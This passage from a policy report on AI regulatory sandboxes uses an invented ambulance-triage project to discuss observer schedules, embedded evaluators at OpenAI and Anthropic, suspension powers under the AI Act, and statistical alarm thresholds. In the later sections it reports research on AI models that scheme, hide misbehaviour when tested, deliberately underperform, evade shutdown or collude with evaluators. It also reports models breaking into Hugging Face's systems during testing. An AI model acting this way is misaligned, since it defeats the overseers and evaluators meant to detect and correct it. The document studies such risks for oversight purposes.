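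The NRC has the legal authority to insist on an office inside a power plant because nobody may run a plant without its licence. Neither the EU nor the US requires a licence to train an AI model, and the AI Office's inspection powers are weak before release. American officials normally need consent or a warrant to inspect business premises, and the courts make exceptions only for a few closely regulated industries. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with it, but permanent supervision would need a broader law. Wills also warns that wide discretion could lead to arbitrary decisions, leave companies unsure how to comply, and gradually expand to matters other regulators handle better.

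Companies can accept permanent outside observers without a law requiring it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting a team of outside reviewers with ongoing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and the company reached agreements with assessors in November 2026. A company that volunteers can also withdraw, or suffer reputational harm when the evaluators publish a problem that a less open rival keeps quiet.

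A sandbox is voluntary too, and observers lose access when participation ends. If the invented company starts training a new version in August 2028, the authority won't learn about it unless the company applies again. This is probably proportionate for a firm with one triage tool, since the tool must still pass a conformity assessment before sale. The gap is serious for a frontier developer, because its riskiest activity may be letting an unreleased model run its own research, and that model may never become a product it could bring into a sandbox.

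### The observation timetable

The invented authority plans its observers' time before the project begins. The figures for the three observers are hours per week, except in the rows for single weeks, which show hours per visit or review.

| Weeks | What they look at | Case officer | Technical expert | Data protection official | Total for the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Sources of the transcripts and the right to use them; a sample of 400 transcripts; tests of the published model before fine-tuning | 8 | 16 | 10 | 136 |
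| 5–14 | Monday results and meeting; the expert's own checkpoint tests; training log; tests for leaked caller details | 4 | 10 | 2 | 160 |
| 7 and 11 | A day at the company: interviews with staff and a practice halt of the chips | 6 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 and 14 | A colleague from outside the project reads the notes and raw results (4 hours each time) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 15–18 | Final test on the sealed calls, and all earlier scores for comparison | 4 | 12 | 1 | 68 |
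| 19–24 | Silent trial: rankings against the crews' findings, the incident log, and one shift in the control room | 6 | 6 | 2 | 84 |
| 25–26 | Deletion of the transcripts; records for the exit report | 10 | 6 | 8 | 48 |

The total is 528 hours, or about half a full-time post for 26 weeks. The technical expert accounts for 272 of them. The observers' weekly hours are highest in the first four weeks because of the data checks.

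On a Monday during training, the expert receives the company's results at noon and has two hours to read them and choose her tests. She starts the tests at 14:00, as the meeting opens. The company sets aside 200 accelerator-hours, which is just over three hours on all 64 chips, so the tests finish by about 17:10 and she has 50 minutes to study the answers before the next stage starts at 18:00. If the tests overrun, she will have to decide whether a worrying partial result justifies delaying the run, which is easier if the parties have already agreed which scores require action. She spends another four hours on Tuesday reading the training log.

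The company sets aside ten hours a week to prepare results, attend the meeting and answer questions, or 260 hours over the project. An observer who asks for a new chart every week could easily double that, so the case officer collects all requests and sends them in one message on Tuesday afternoon.

Two technical experts, each with 1,500 hours a year for sandbox work, could follow eleven projects of this size. Twenty projects would need four experts. Even with enough hours over the year, one expert cannot test all the checkpoints on Monday afternoon if several participants finish a training stage every Sunday. The authority should therefore agree different test days with different participants before they sign their plans, and name a deputy for each expert in case of illness.

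## How regulators and researchers communicate

Over the hypothetical project's 26 weeks, observers and staff will have hundreds of small exchanges, such as a question about a test score or a remark during a demonstration. Most will have no legal effect, but a few could decide whether the company later pays a fine. Before the project starts, the parties should agree on who speaks for each side, how quickly the other side must answer, and what legal weight an official's statements carry.

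### Contacts, meetings and the record

Each side names one contact who sends and receives all requests, so the company doesn't have to answer the same question from three officials or reconcile different answers from them. In the invented project, the contacts are the research lead and the case officer. Each has a deputy who reads the correspondence every week and can take over at short notice. The exception is the technical expert, who questions the engineers directly because on Mondays she has 50 minutes to study her test results before the next training stage starts.

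The parties should meet about as often as there is something new to look at, which in the invented project means weekly, after each checkpoint. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI also met weekly in 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models but does not regulate them. They had ad-hoc exchanges between meetings, and the institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. The institute's American counterpart found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched them within one business day of the reports.

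Legal questions take longer. The invented authority promises written answers within five working days, so if the company asks on Monday whether it may use certain calls in the stage starting that evening, the answer will arrive after the stage has finished. If the answer is no, the company will have wasted €26,880. It should send any question about the data for stage 6 by the Monday when stage 5 starts.

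Some news can't wait for a meeting, and the plan already requires the company to telephone the authority within four hours if, for example, call data leak. Someone must be able to answer at any hour, so the authority needs a duty rota, and the company should ring the number once before training begins. The caller has to reach a person, because an unread email would leave each side believing that the other was dealing with the problem.

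Everything else goes into one written record that both sides can read. The case officer writes a short note of each meeting by the next day, and the company has two working days to correct it. If they still disagree about what someone said, both versions stay in the record. Nobody deletes or overwrites entries, so corrections are added as new, dated ones. The authority keeps its internal assessments in its own files.

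### What an official's words count for

An email in which an official writes "we see no problem with this" could be a considered legal opinion or a polite way to end a conversation. To avoid the ambiguity, the authority puts one of four labels on every message:

| Label | Invented example | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Why did stage 6 use fewer calls than stage 5?" | Answers it; it need not change anything |
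| Informal view | "Calls from nursing homes may deserve a separate test." | Considers it and is free to ignore it |
| Formal guidance | "A screen on which dispatchers can override every ranking, as described in your letter of 6 March, satisfies Article 14(4)(d)." | Follows it and keeps proof that it did |
| Binding decision | "The authority suspends the silent trial from today." | Complies, and may challenge the decision |

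The label matters because a participant keeps its protection from AI Act fines only if it follows the authority's guidance in good faith. A company that relies on this protection has to show that the authority gave guidance on the point and that the company followed it.

The AI Act refers to "guidance" without requiring a particular form, so a company that acted on an informal view could still argue that it deserves protection. Labelling the view "informal" would not bind a court, but it would be good evidence of what both sides understood at the time.

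Formal guidance should state the facts it assumes. For example, if the company later removes the override button, the guidance in the table no longer covers its screen. Only the case officer may send formal guidance, after a colleague from the legal department has checked it. A binding decision should name its legal basis, which is the sandbox plan for an order to pause for three days and the Act for a suspension.

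Labels could also make officials too cautious. An authority that worries about being held to its words may call everything an informal view, and the participant would then leave the sandbox with advice but no protection. The invented plan lets the company ask the authority to reissue any informal view as formal guidance. The authority must do so within five working days or explain in writing why it won't.

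### Workshops in Norway and written steers in Britain

Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, has run a sandbox for AI since 2021. It chooses a few legal questions with each participant, works through them in workshops with lawyers and technologists from both sides, and publishes an exit report.

One of these reports concerns NAV, Norway's labour and welfare administration, which wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. Datatilsynet thought the law supported using such predictions in NAV's casework, but doubted that it clearly allowed NAV to train the model on past claimants' data. Workshops suit questions like this because the legal answer depends on technical details that neither group of specialists fully knows.

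Another report covers Secure Practice, a security firm that planned to profile employees' knowledge of cyber risks and offer them suitable training. The project also consulted employees and a trade union. The firm and the authority concluded that employers should receive group statistics but no individual profiles.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, relies more on writing in the sandbox it opened in 2019. Its published reports also describe workshops, but much of the work is commenting on drafts and sending what it calls "informal steers". In its work with Jisc, which provides digital services to universities, the ICO reviewed drafts of a code of practice on using student data to identify people who may need support.

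The ICO also separated advice from enforcement in its terms. It assured first-round participants that an accidental breach during development would not immediately lead to enforcement action if they cooperated. At the end, they could get a "statement of regulatory comfort", which records that the ICO had found no sign of a breach in the information it had received. The statement does not cover anything a participant left out.

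Both methods were designed for questions that can wait a few weeks, not for a model that changes every week, so a sandbox that follows training also needs the weekly meeting and the urgent channel. The published reports contain little about how officials dealt with employees who privately disagreed with their employer. AI companies' contracts with outside assessors cover that problem in more detail.

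### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will examine its models from inside the company. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will send six people for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the research lab Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

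None of the four has any public powers, so they cannot compel anyone to answer, seize a document or stop a training run.

The contracts also restrict whom Apollo's assessors may talk to. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses the employees authorised to speak with Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. Assessors approached by an employee who isn't on the list must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Formal conversations must go on record, and Apollo's team works on OpenAI's devices, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) explains. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal chat.

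*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. Apollo may publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

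There is a reasonable case for attestation, since an engineer may be wrong about a system that a colleague built, and the company should be able to correct the mistake before it appears in a public report. But a request for attestation also reveals to OpenAI what somebody said, and when only a few approved people know the subject, managers can probably guess who it was. An employee who understands this may keep quiet about problems that do not appear in the data.

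OpenAI's main reason for the limits is that embedded assessment is new and has no agreed standards. It told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the list, and that there is a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

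Critics compare the terms with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Von Arx said that someone who can discuss work only with approved colleagues, and has no chat, hardly has an employee's access. She values interviews because staff tell outsiders what they are missing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for often approving the individual assessors as well as the staff they meet, and for setting different terms for each organisation. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of the promise. He also says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

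In September, Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise earlier in development. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo accepted the narrower pilot on the condition that it could publicly explain the limits of its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this essential.

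In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the access OpenAI initially intended to give, and he objected to public pressure while talks were continuing. According to Infobae, he said that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

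Without an example, outsiders can't judge how tight the limit is, but the mismatch between Apollo's task and its access is easier to see. Apollo is supposed to assess, among other things, whether models have worked against their developers during internal use, and records from one phase of training can't be used to determine that. Nightingale expects Apollo to have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. The announcement left room for the disagreement by promising "selected" models and checkpoints. A sandbox plan can avoid such disagreements by naming the runs, checkpoints and records needed to answer each question.

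### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic has promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training and speak with staff. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (October 2026) collects reactions to Anthropic's decision to give METR such access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs warned that six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A small regulator would have the same difficulty, and communication channels don't help much if nobody has time to use them.

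Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled.

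When METR assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, it worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version. Readers cannot see what an edit has changed, whereas a redaction at least shows that something is missing. In a sandbox, the participant should therefore send its corrections as comments and leave the drafting to the authority.

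### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced the agreements, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

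The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

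The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company may legitimately dismiss someone who gives secrets to outsiders without permission, but an employee whose job is to inform outsiders will inevitably handle secrets. The case shows how vulnerable a contact person is when the limits of the job are unclear. Whatever the true reason for the dismissals, other employees may decide it is safest to give assessors short answers.

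The law also treats reports to a private assessor differently from reports to a regulator. California's frontier AI law protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not include outside assessors among those recipients. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. An employee with reasonable grounds can report directly to the public authority that the member state has designated to receive such reports. If the employer then punishes the employee, the employer has to prove in court that it acted for another reason.

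### A protocol for the invented sandbox

The Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of law. An engineer in the invented company who thinks a test is too easy, or that a colleague discarded awkward results, may have no breach to report. The company also has only 40 employees, so the directive's general duty to set up an internal reporting channel, which starts at 50, does not apply. The parties therefore add their own rules in Annex B of the plan:

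> The research lead is the company's contact and the case officer is the authority's. A message from the authority without a label is treated as a question. Any employee may speak to an observer about the project without asking or telling the company, and the company will not try to find out who did or penalise anyone for information about the project given in good faith. Observers may ask questions and run tests, but they do not propose changes to the data, settings or training method in conversation. The case officer sends suggestions in writing as informal views, and the company records whether it adopted them and why. Staff enter every decision to change the data, settings or tests in the shared record on the same day, wherever they made it. If the contacts disagree about access or a label, the company's chief executive and the head of the authority's sandbox unit decide together within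 two working days.

Employees are not parties to the sandbox agreement, so the company must also give each of them the second paragraph in a signed letter. The letter should say that the promise covers this project's trade secrets, because the officials and their technical expert have a duty of confidentiality. The promise does not cover the company's other products.

In a team this small, a promise not to look for the source may not protect them. Suppose eight people work on training, and one tells the expert that somebody removed difficult calls before the stage 4 test. If she asks about stage 4 the next morning, her source is easy to identify. So she uses the usual Tuesday message to ask for the list of calls excluded from every test so far. During the visits in weeks 7 and 11, the observers also speak privately to all eight for 15 minutes each, so that nobody stands out for talking to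 them. The company must tell the authority within two working days if anyone leaves the training team, and the observers then offer that person an interview.

These precautions cannot stop a determined employer from finding another pretext for retaliation. If an employee suspects retaliation, the observer should refer them to the public reporting authority, where the directive's protection is strongest. A promise in the sandbox plan mainly helps people whose concerns don't warrant going to that authority.

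The ban on casual suggestions protects the research as well as the observers' judgement. For example, the expert might mention in week 9 that she would drop calls shorter than ten seconds because they are mostly noise. The engineers want to please an official, so they remove 6,000 of the 200,000 transcripts for stage 6. Some of those callers had collapsed while speaking, so checkpoint 6 ranks silent calls too low. The company has to spend €26,880 repeating the stage and cannot claim that it followed formal guidance.

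She can still report faults, and must if patients could be at risk. When she finds that the model underrates strokes in callers who sound drunk, she describes the type of call and gives the company 20 of her 40 examples to work on the problem. She keeps the other 20 back, like the sealed test calls, to evaluate the next checkpoint.

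## When the regulator may step in during training

Observers of a training run will see many things that worry them, but few that justify stopping the work. The AI Act allows an authority to suspend a project only when a particular test is met. Most of what an authority does during training stops short of suspension.

### The test in Article 57(11)

Under *Article 57*, the company must mitigate any significant risk identified during the project, and the authority may suspend the testing, or the company's participation, "if no effective mitigation is possible". To suspend either, the authority therefore has to show that a significant risk exists and that nothing short of stopping would deal with it.

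The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a small chance of a death can be as great a risk as frequent minor errors. It does not define "significant". Someone must have identified the risk, which suggests that the authority needs specific evidence, such as a test result or an entry in the training log.

The condition about mitigation comes after a comma, next to the words about participation, so a lawyer could argue that it applies only to participation and that the authority may suspend testing even when a remedy is available. The European Commission's draft rules applied the condition to both testing and participation, which is the safer reading for an authority that may have to defend its decision in court.

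The same draft let an authority treat even a harmless breach of the sandbox plan as a case where no mitigation is possible. Since the common rules cannot widen the powers in the Act, a company suspended on that ground would have a good argument that the authority must still show a risk.

The test is hard to meet while a project like the invented ambulance tool is still in training. Suppose checkpoint 5 ranks heart attacks too low. The fault could kill someone if the tool went live, but no dispatcher is using it, and the company can repeat the stage or discard the checkpoint. An effective mitigation is nearly always available for a model that nobody uses. The test is easier to meet in two situations. If the company is training on records it has no right to use, it is already harming the callers' rights. And if a model is capable enough to be dangerous in the hands of the company's own staff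 or a thief, keeping it off the market does not remove the risk.

### From a question to a pause

Suspension is rarely justified, so the authority needs milder responses, and the parties should agree on them before training starts. The invented plan lists six such responses.

| Response | When it fits | Basis | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A result is puzzling | None needed | "Why did the score on children's calls fall after stage 3?" |
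| Request for information | The answer leaves a gap | The plan, and the right to information in the Commission's draft | The list of transcripts used in stage 4 |
| Extra test | The doubt concerns how the model behaves | The 200 accelerator-hours a week in the plan | 300 more calls from children |
| Required change | A test confirms a significant risk | The duty to mitigate in Article 57(11) | The company repeats stage 4 without a faulty batch, for €26,880 |
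| Limit on scale or data | The cause is unknown and more training could make the fault worse | The same duty, or data protection law | Stage 5 uses 50,000 transcripts instead of 200,000 |
| Pause | Harm is under way, or the next stage would be hard to undo | The plan, for up to three days | The chips stand idle, for up to €11,520 |

When the authority requires a change, it should state the risk and how far it must fall, and leave the choice of remedy to the company. The authority cannot rewrite the sandbox plan on its own, but it can hold the company to its duty to mitigate. If the case officer orders the company to remove a batch of calls and the model gets worse, the authority shares the blame and its observers will find it harder to judge the result impartially.

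The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises mainly rich countries on policy, treats proportionality as a condition of a well-run sandbox. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) summarise its criteria, under which a regulator should ask whether its intervention is the least intrusive means available and should define safeguards in advance. The regulator does not have to try every milder response first. If a checkpoint outputs a caller's address, for example, the engineer on duty halts the run at once, before anyone asks questions.

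Regulators with strong powers also start with mild measures. In November 2026, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), although the Commission could already fine providers.

### What should oblige someone to act

A trigger is an event or measured value, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to act. Without one, observers and researchers have to argue about whether a result is bad enough to act on while the next stage is pending.

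A breach of the plan is the easiest trigger to prove, because the regulator only has to compare what the company promised with what it did. But a company can keep every promise and still train a harmful model, or break one without causing harm. A breach is therefore a better reason to ask questions than to intervene, unless the broken promise was itself a safeguard, such as keeping the call data isolated.

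A serious incident is strong evidence of danger, but it comes too late to help during training, so the invented plan relies on its own list of less serious events.

A rule based on a measured failure rate can require someone to act before anybody is hurt. It suits a system with one task and a known right answer, like the ambulance tool. Its weakness is that chance sometimes makes a sound model do badly on a test or a faulty one do well.

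Developers of general-purpose models look instead for dangerous capabilities at a checkpoint, such as the ability to break into computer networks. The EU's Code of Practice for these models asks for such testing during development. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes evaluations as integral to a model's whole life cycle, and the law firm Kennedys explains that providers undertake to run lighter evaluations at trigger points. The chapter covers only providers of the most capable models and does not apply to AI systems, so the ambulance company falls outside it. The UK AI Security Institute has suggested testing a model when it passes the previous best on general benchmarks during training. One safety framework that METR (2025) has put online includes safety margins, so that a developer can respond before a model reaches the dangerous level.

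### Forecasts of harm

Capability triggers can miss a dangerous ability that nobody thought to measure, and they detect other dangerous abilities only after the model has them. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (June 2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes using predictions instead. A public agency, or a contractor working for it, would build several forecasting systems, called "evaluators", on top of frontier models. The evaluators would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier developer. Each would estimate the probability of particular disasters 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead if current research plans continued.

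Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. One example assumes that OpenAI releases GPT-7 to general users before June 2028 without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. The evaluators would estimate the probability that an incident to which the model contributed substantially will have killed at least a million people by June 2029. If the estimate rose above a set level, the developer would have to pause frontier development and people would audit its work. The developer could resume once the forecast risk of restarting had stayed low for a fixed period.

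Forecasts are attractive because they can change before anything has gone wrong, but nobody can check them directly. A million-death incident has never happened, so forecasts of 1% and 5% will both look right for years. Abaluck proposes testing the evaluators on related events that happen often enough to score, such as release dates, results on future benchmarks and small security failures. In the June 2026 analysis, the best language models were about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Abaluck would therefore add superforecasters' predictions until the models matched them, and would not rely on the evaluators before that comparison.

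A developer, or a model trying to avoid a shutdown, might also hide information from the evaluators, and a model might collude with them. Abaluck's precautions include using evaluators of different origins, not telling developers which ones are in use, and severely penalizing concealment. Abaluck acknowledges that these would not rule out evasion by a capable model.

An EU authority could not simply adopt a trigger based on forecasts. A forecast fits the Act's definition of risk, which starts from probability, but the authority would also have to show that the risk was significant and that no mitigation would work. A probability alone does not show whether mitigation would work. Abaluck similarly concedes that the forecasts can show that some action is needed without showing which.

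An ambulance tool doesn't need full forecasting, but a modest version could help. After each stage, the technical expert could write down her probability that the next checkpoint will fail its test. By the end of training she would have nine predictions to compare with the results, which is too few to measure her accuracy well but enough to show whether she is badly overconfident.

### Why testing the finished model is too late

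An authority could avoid all this by waiting for the final model and testing it thoroughly. Evidence from 2026 gives several reasons not to.

Some harm happens before release. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still being tested. Developers also use unreleased models internally, often with fewer restrictions than customers' versions have. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that such a system may be able to change the company's code and launch training runs, and that a company can keep altering it without ever producing a finished version to inspect. The Code of Practice requires a new assessment when capabilities change significantly, but they note that the company decides what counts as significant. They contrast this with medicine, where drug companies must submit their trial protocols before testing begins.

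Training can also remove the signs of a problem without removing the problem. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes how this might happen with "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model escapes detection if it misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught and nobody can follow its reasoning. Early in training, it may misjudge when to act or reason in ways people can still follow, so testers could catch it at a checkpoint even if the finished model would look harmless.

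Developers can contribute to this without meaning to. They may see alarming reasoning at a checkpoint, add training examples with better-looking reasoning, and continue training. Each correction may be sensible, but enough of them in effect train the model to produce reasoning that looks good. Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to test checkpoints, inspect the training data, and review the record of what the developer noticed and how it reacted. Outsiders cannot reconstruct that record from the finished model alone.

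Experiments support this argument. In a July 2026 study, Apollo Research found that the reinforcement learning used on production models made them seek reward more, while visible misbehaviour was falling. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the organisation, described a related result in a November 2025 talk. According to a summary of Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, models behaved worse in secret when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and better when researchers strengthened it. A model may therefore do well on a final test partly because it recognises that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that some models also deliberately underperform on tests of ability.

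The case for assessing models during training is unproven. Apollo Research is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect then, and in July 2026 it wrote that nobody had yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments. It also intends to carry out these assessments, so it stands to benefit from demand for them. But it argues that even a plausible risk is enough to justify the assessments, and the burden is fairly low because assessors can work alongside the training run without delaying a release.

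For the ambulance tool, the reason is cost and delay. Suppose a faulty batch of data enters at stage 3 and nobody tests the model until the final test in week 15. The company would have to repeat stages 3 to 10, at a cost of €215,040. The repeat would last until about week 23, leaving too little time for a six-week silent trial before the sandbox closes in week 26.

### Counting errors every week

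Frequent testing creates a statistical problem, because each test is another chance for random variation to look like a fault. In the invented project, the medical directors of the ambulance services worry most that the system will put calls at least two urgency classes too low. They find that dispatchers made this error in about 2% of past calls, and the parties adopt 2% as the tolerance. They apply this tolerance to every checkpoint because the published model is already close to it before fine-tuning.

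Each Monday the technical expert tests the new checkpoint on 500 calls that the model has never seen. The ambulance services release them that day from a sealed reserve, separate from the two test sets of 6,000. A model with a true error rate of exactly 2% will make 10 such errors on average, but the number varies from one sample to the next. The binomial distribution gives the probability of at least 16 errors:

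P(16 or more) = Σ C(500, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(500−k), summed from k = 16 to 500, = 4.7%

An alarm set at 16 errors therefore goes off in about one week in 21 when nothing is wrong. The chance of no false alarm in ten weeks is 0.953^10, or 61.8%, so the chance of at least one is 38.2%. If each alarm led to a three-day pause, the company would have a better than one-in-three chance of losing €11,520 or more for no reason.

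Raising the alarm threshold to 20 errors cuts the probability of a false alarm to 0.31% in any one week and 3.1% over ten weeks. But it also makes the test much more likely to miss a real fault. If a faulty batch doubled the error rate to 4%, the model would make 20 errors on average, and the expert would miss the fault in the 46.8% of tests with fewer than 20. With the threshold at 16, the expert would miss it in only 15.1% of tests.

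If a test misses a faulty model, the company can still catch it the next week, when it tests again. With the alarm at 20, the chance of missing the same 4% model two Mondays in a row is 22%. By then the company has spent €53,760 on two further stages that build on the fault.

These false-alarm figures are for a model whose true rate is exactly at the tolerance. If the true rate is 1%, an alarm set at 16 goes off less than once in 10,000 weeks. A company can largely avoid false alarms by building a model whose true rate is well below the tolerance.

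Observers are also more likely to raise a false alarm when they ask more questions. The expert deliberately varies her tests, and might look at strokes, children, bad lines and foreign accents separately. If she checked 20 groups that did not overlap, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "fault" in a sound model. A surprise in a group she first picked that day is therefore a good reason to run an extra test, but a weak reason to pause.

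### What clinical trials do about it

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A large drug trial often has a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the trial's sponsor, normally the drug company, and who look at the results while the trial is running. The researchers usually do not know which patients received the drug. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor decides.

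Statisticians showed in the 1960s that testing a trial's data repeatedly as they accumulate raises the chance of a false finding. If a committee runs five tests and accepts the usual 5% chance of error each time, the overall chance is about 14%. Committees can keep the total at 5% by setting stricter limits for the interim analyses in advance. Stuart Pocock's 1977 method uses the same limit, about 1.6%, for all five analyses. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 method requires very strong evidence at the first analysis and relaxes the limit to about 4% by the last, so a trial stops early only if the result is dramatic.

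Both ideas apply to the ambulance model. An alarm at 20 every week is a constant limit, like Pocock's. The parties could instead keep 20 for the first nine checkpoints and use 18 for the tenth, which goes on to the final test. The overall chance of a false alarm would be 4.1%, and the chance of missing a 4% error rate in the tenth checkpoint would fall from 46.8% to 29.2%.

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, so each analysis can add the new patients to the old ones. The ambulance model changes every week, so if the expert added up the errors from all the checkpoints so far, several good ones could hide a bad one. A running total is still useful for finding a small, steady excess. A model that made 13 errors every week would never trigger an alarm set at 16, but after ten weeks it would have made 130 errors in 5,000 calls. A total that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the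 time if the true rate were 2%.

Committees also rarely act on one number. They may ask for a fresh analysis or check whether the data are complete before they recommend stopping. Similarly, the expert can retest a checkpoint on another 500 new calls the same afternoon, and the authority acts only if both tests reach 16.

| Rule | False alarm in one week | At least one in ten weeks | Chance of missing a 4% error rate in one week | New calls needed over ten weeks |
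|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 errors in 500 | 4.7% | 38.2% | 15.1% | 5,000 |
| 20 errors in 500 | 0.31% | 3.1% | 46.8% | 5,000 |
| 16 in 500, confirmed by 16 in another 500 | 0.22% | 2.2% | 28.0% | About 5,235 on average |
| 33 errors in 1,000 | 0.43% | 4.2% | 11.0% | 10,000 |

The confirming test makes fewer errors of both kinds than the alarm at 20, and it needs few extra calls because most weeks have no second test. Testing 1,000 calls every week misses the fewest faults, but it requires 10,000 past calls with reliable records of what the crews found. Finding those calls could take two ambulance services longer than the training itself.

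The invented parties choose the confirming test and match the response to the strength of the evidence:

If the model rates 16 or more of the 500 calls at least two classes too low, the expert repeats the test on another 500 the same afternoon. If the second test also gives 16 or more, the company postpones the next stage, for up to three days, until it has explained the errors and proposed a remedy. If the second test gives fewer than 16, the company starts the stage on time and answers the expert's questions by Wednesday.

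Monitoring committees usually accept weaker evidence to stop a drug trial for harm than to stop it early for success, because patients are taking the drug. During training, no patient depends on the model, so the authority can tolerate missing some faults for a week. It can tolerate less before the silent trial, and less still if dispatchers are ever to see the rankings. A limit that is reasonable in week 8 would then be too lax.

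### Who sets the threshold

Different people need to set the 2% tolerance and the alarm at 16. The tolerance is a judgement about how many patients a system may put at risk, and it cannot be calculated. The medical directors are better placed than the engineers to propose it, and they can start by comparing the system with dispatchers. That comparison is not enough on its own, because the public may expect a machine to do better than the people it assists.

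The alarm threshold is a trade-off between false alarms and missed faults. The company pays for idle chips, so it would prefer a high threshold. The authority doesn't pay for them and would be criticised for a missed fault, so it would prefer a low one. Both sides should see the table of probabilities before they negotiate, because the difference between thresholds of 16 and 20 is much larger than it sounds.

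They should also fix both numbers before training starts. Because neither side can change the plan alone, this stops the company from raising the alarm level after a bad week and the authority from lowering it after a good one. The plan does not change the authority's legal powers. The authority can still act after a score of 15 if other evidence shows a significant risk, and two scores above 16 do not by themselves satisfy Article 57(11).

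Developers of general-purpose models mostly set their own limits. Kwon and Casper note that the EU framework lets companies define how much risk they consider acceptable. Abaluck would give the decision to the regulator but doesn't specify the level. The only figure Abaluck gives is that a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action, though Abaluck adds that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown. An ambulance service can count past errors to find a sensible limit. Catastrophes have no such record, so any limit depends heavily on how much weight the people setting it give to the benefits they would be delaying.

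### How a participant can contest a reading

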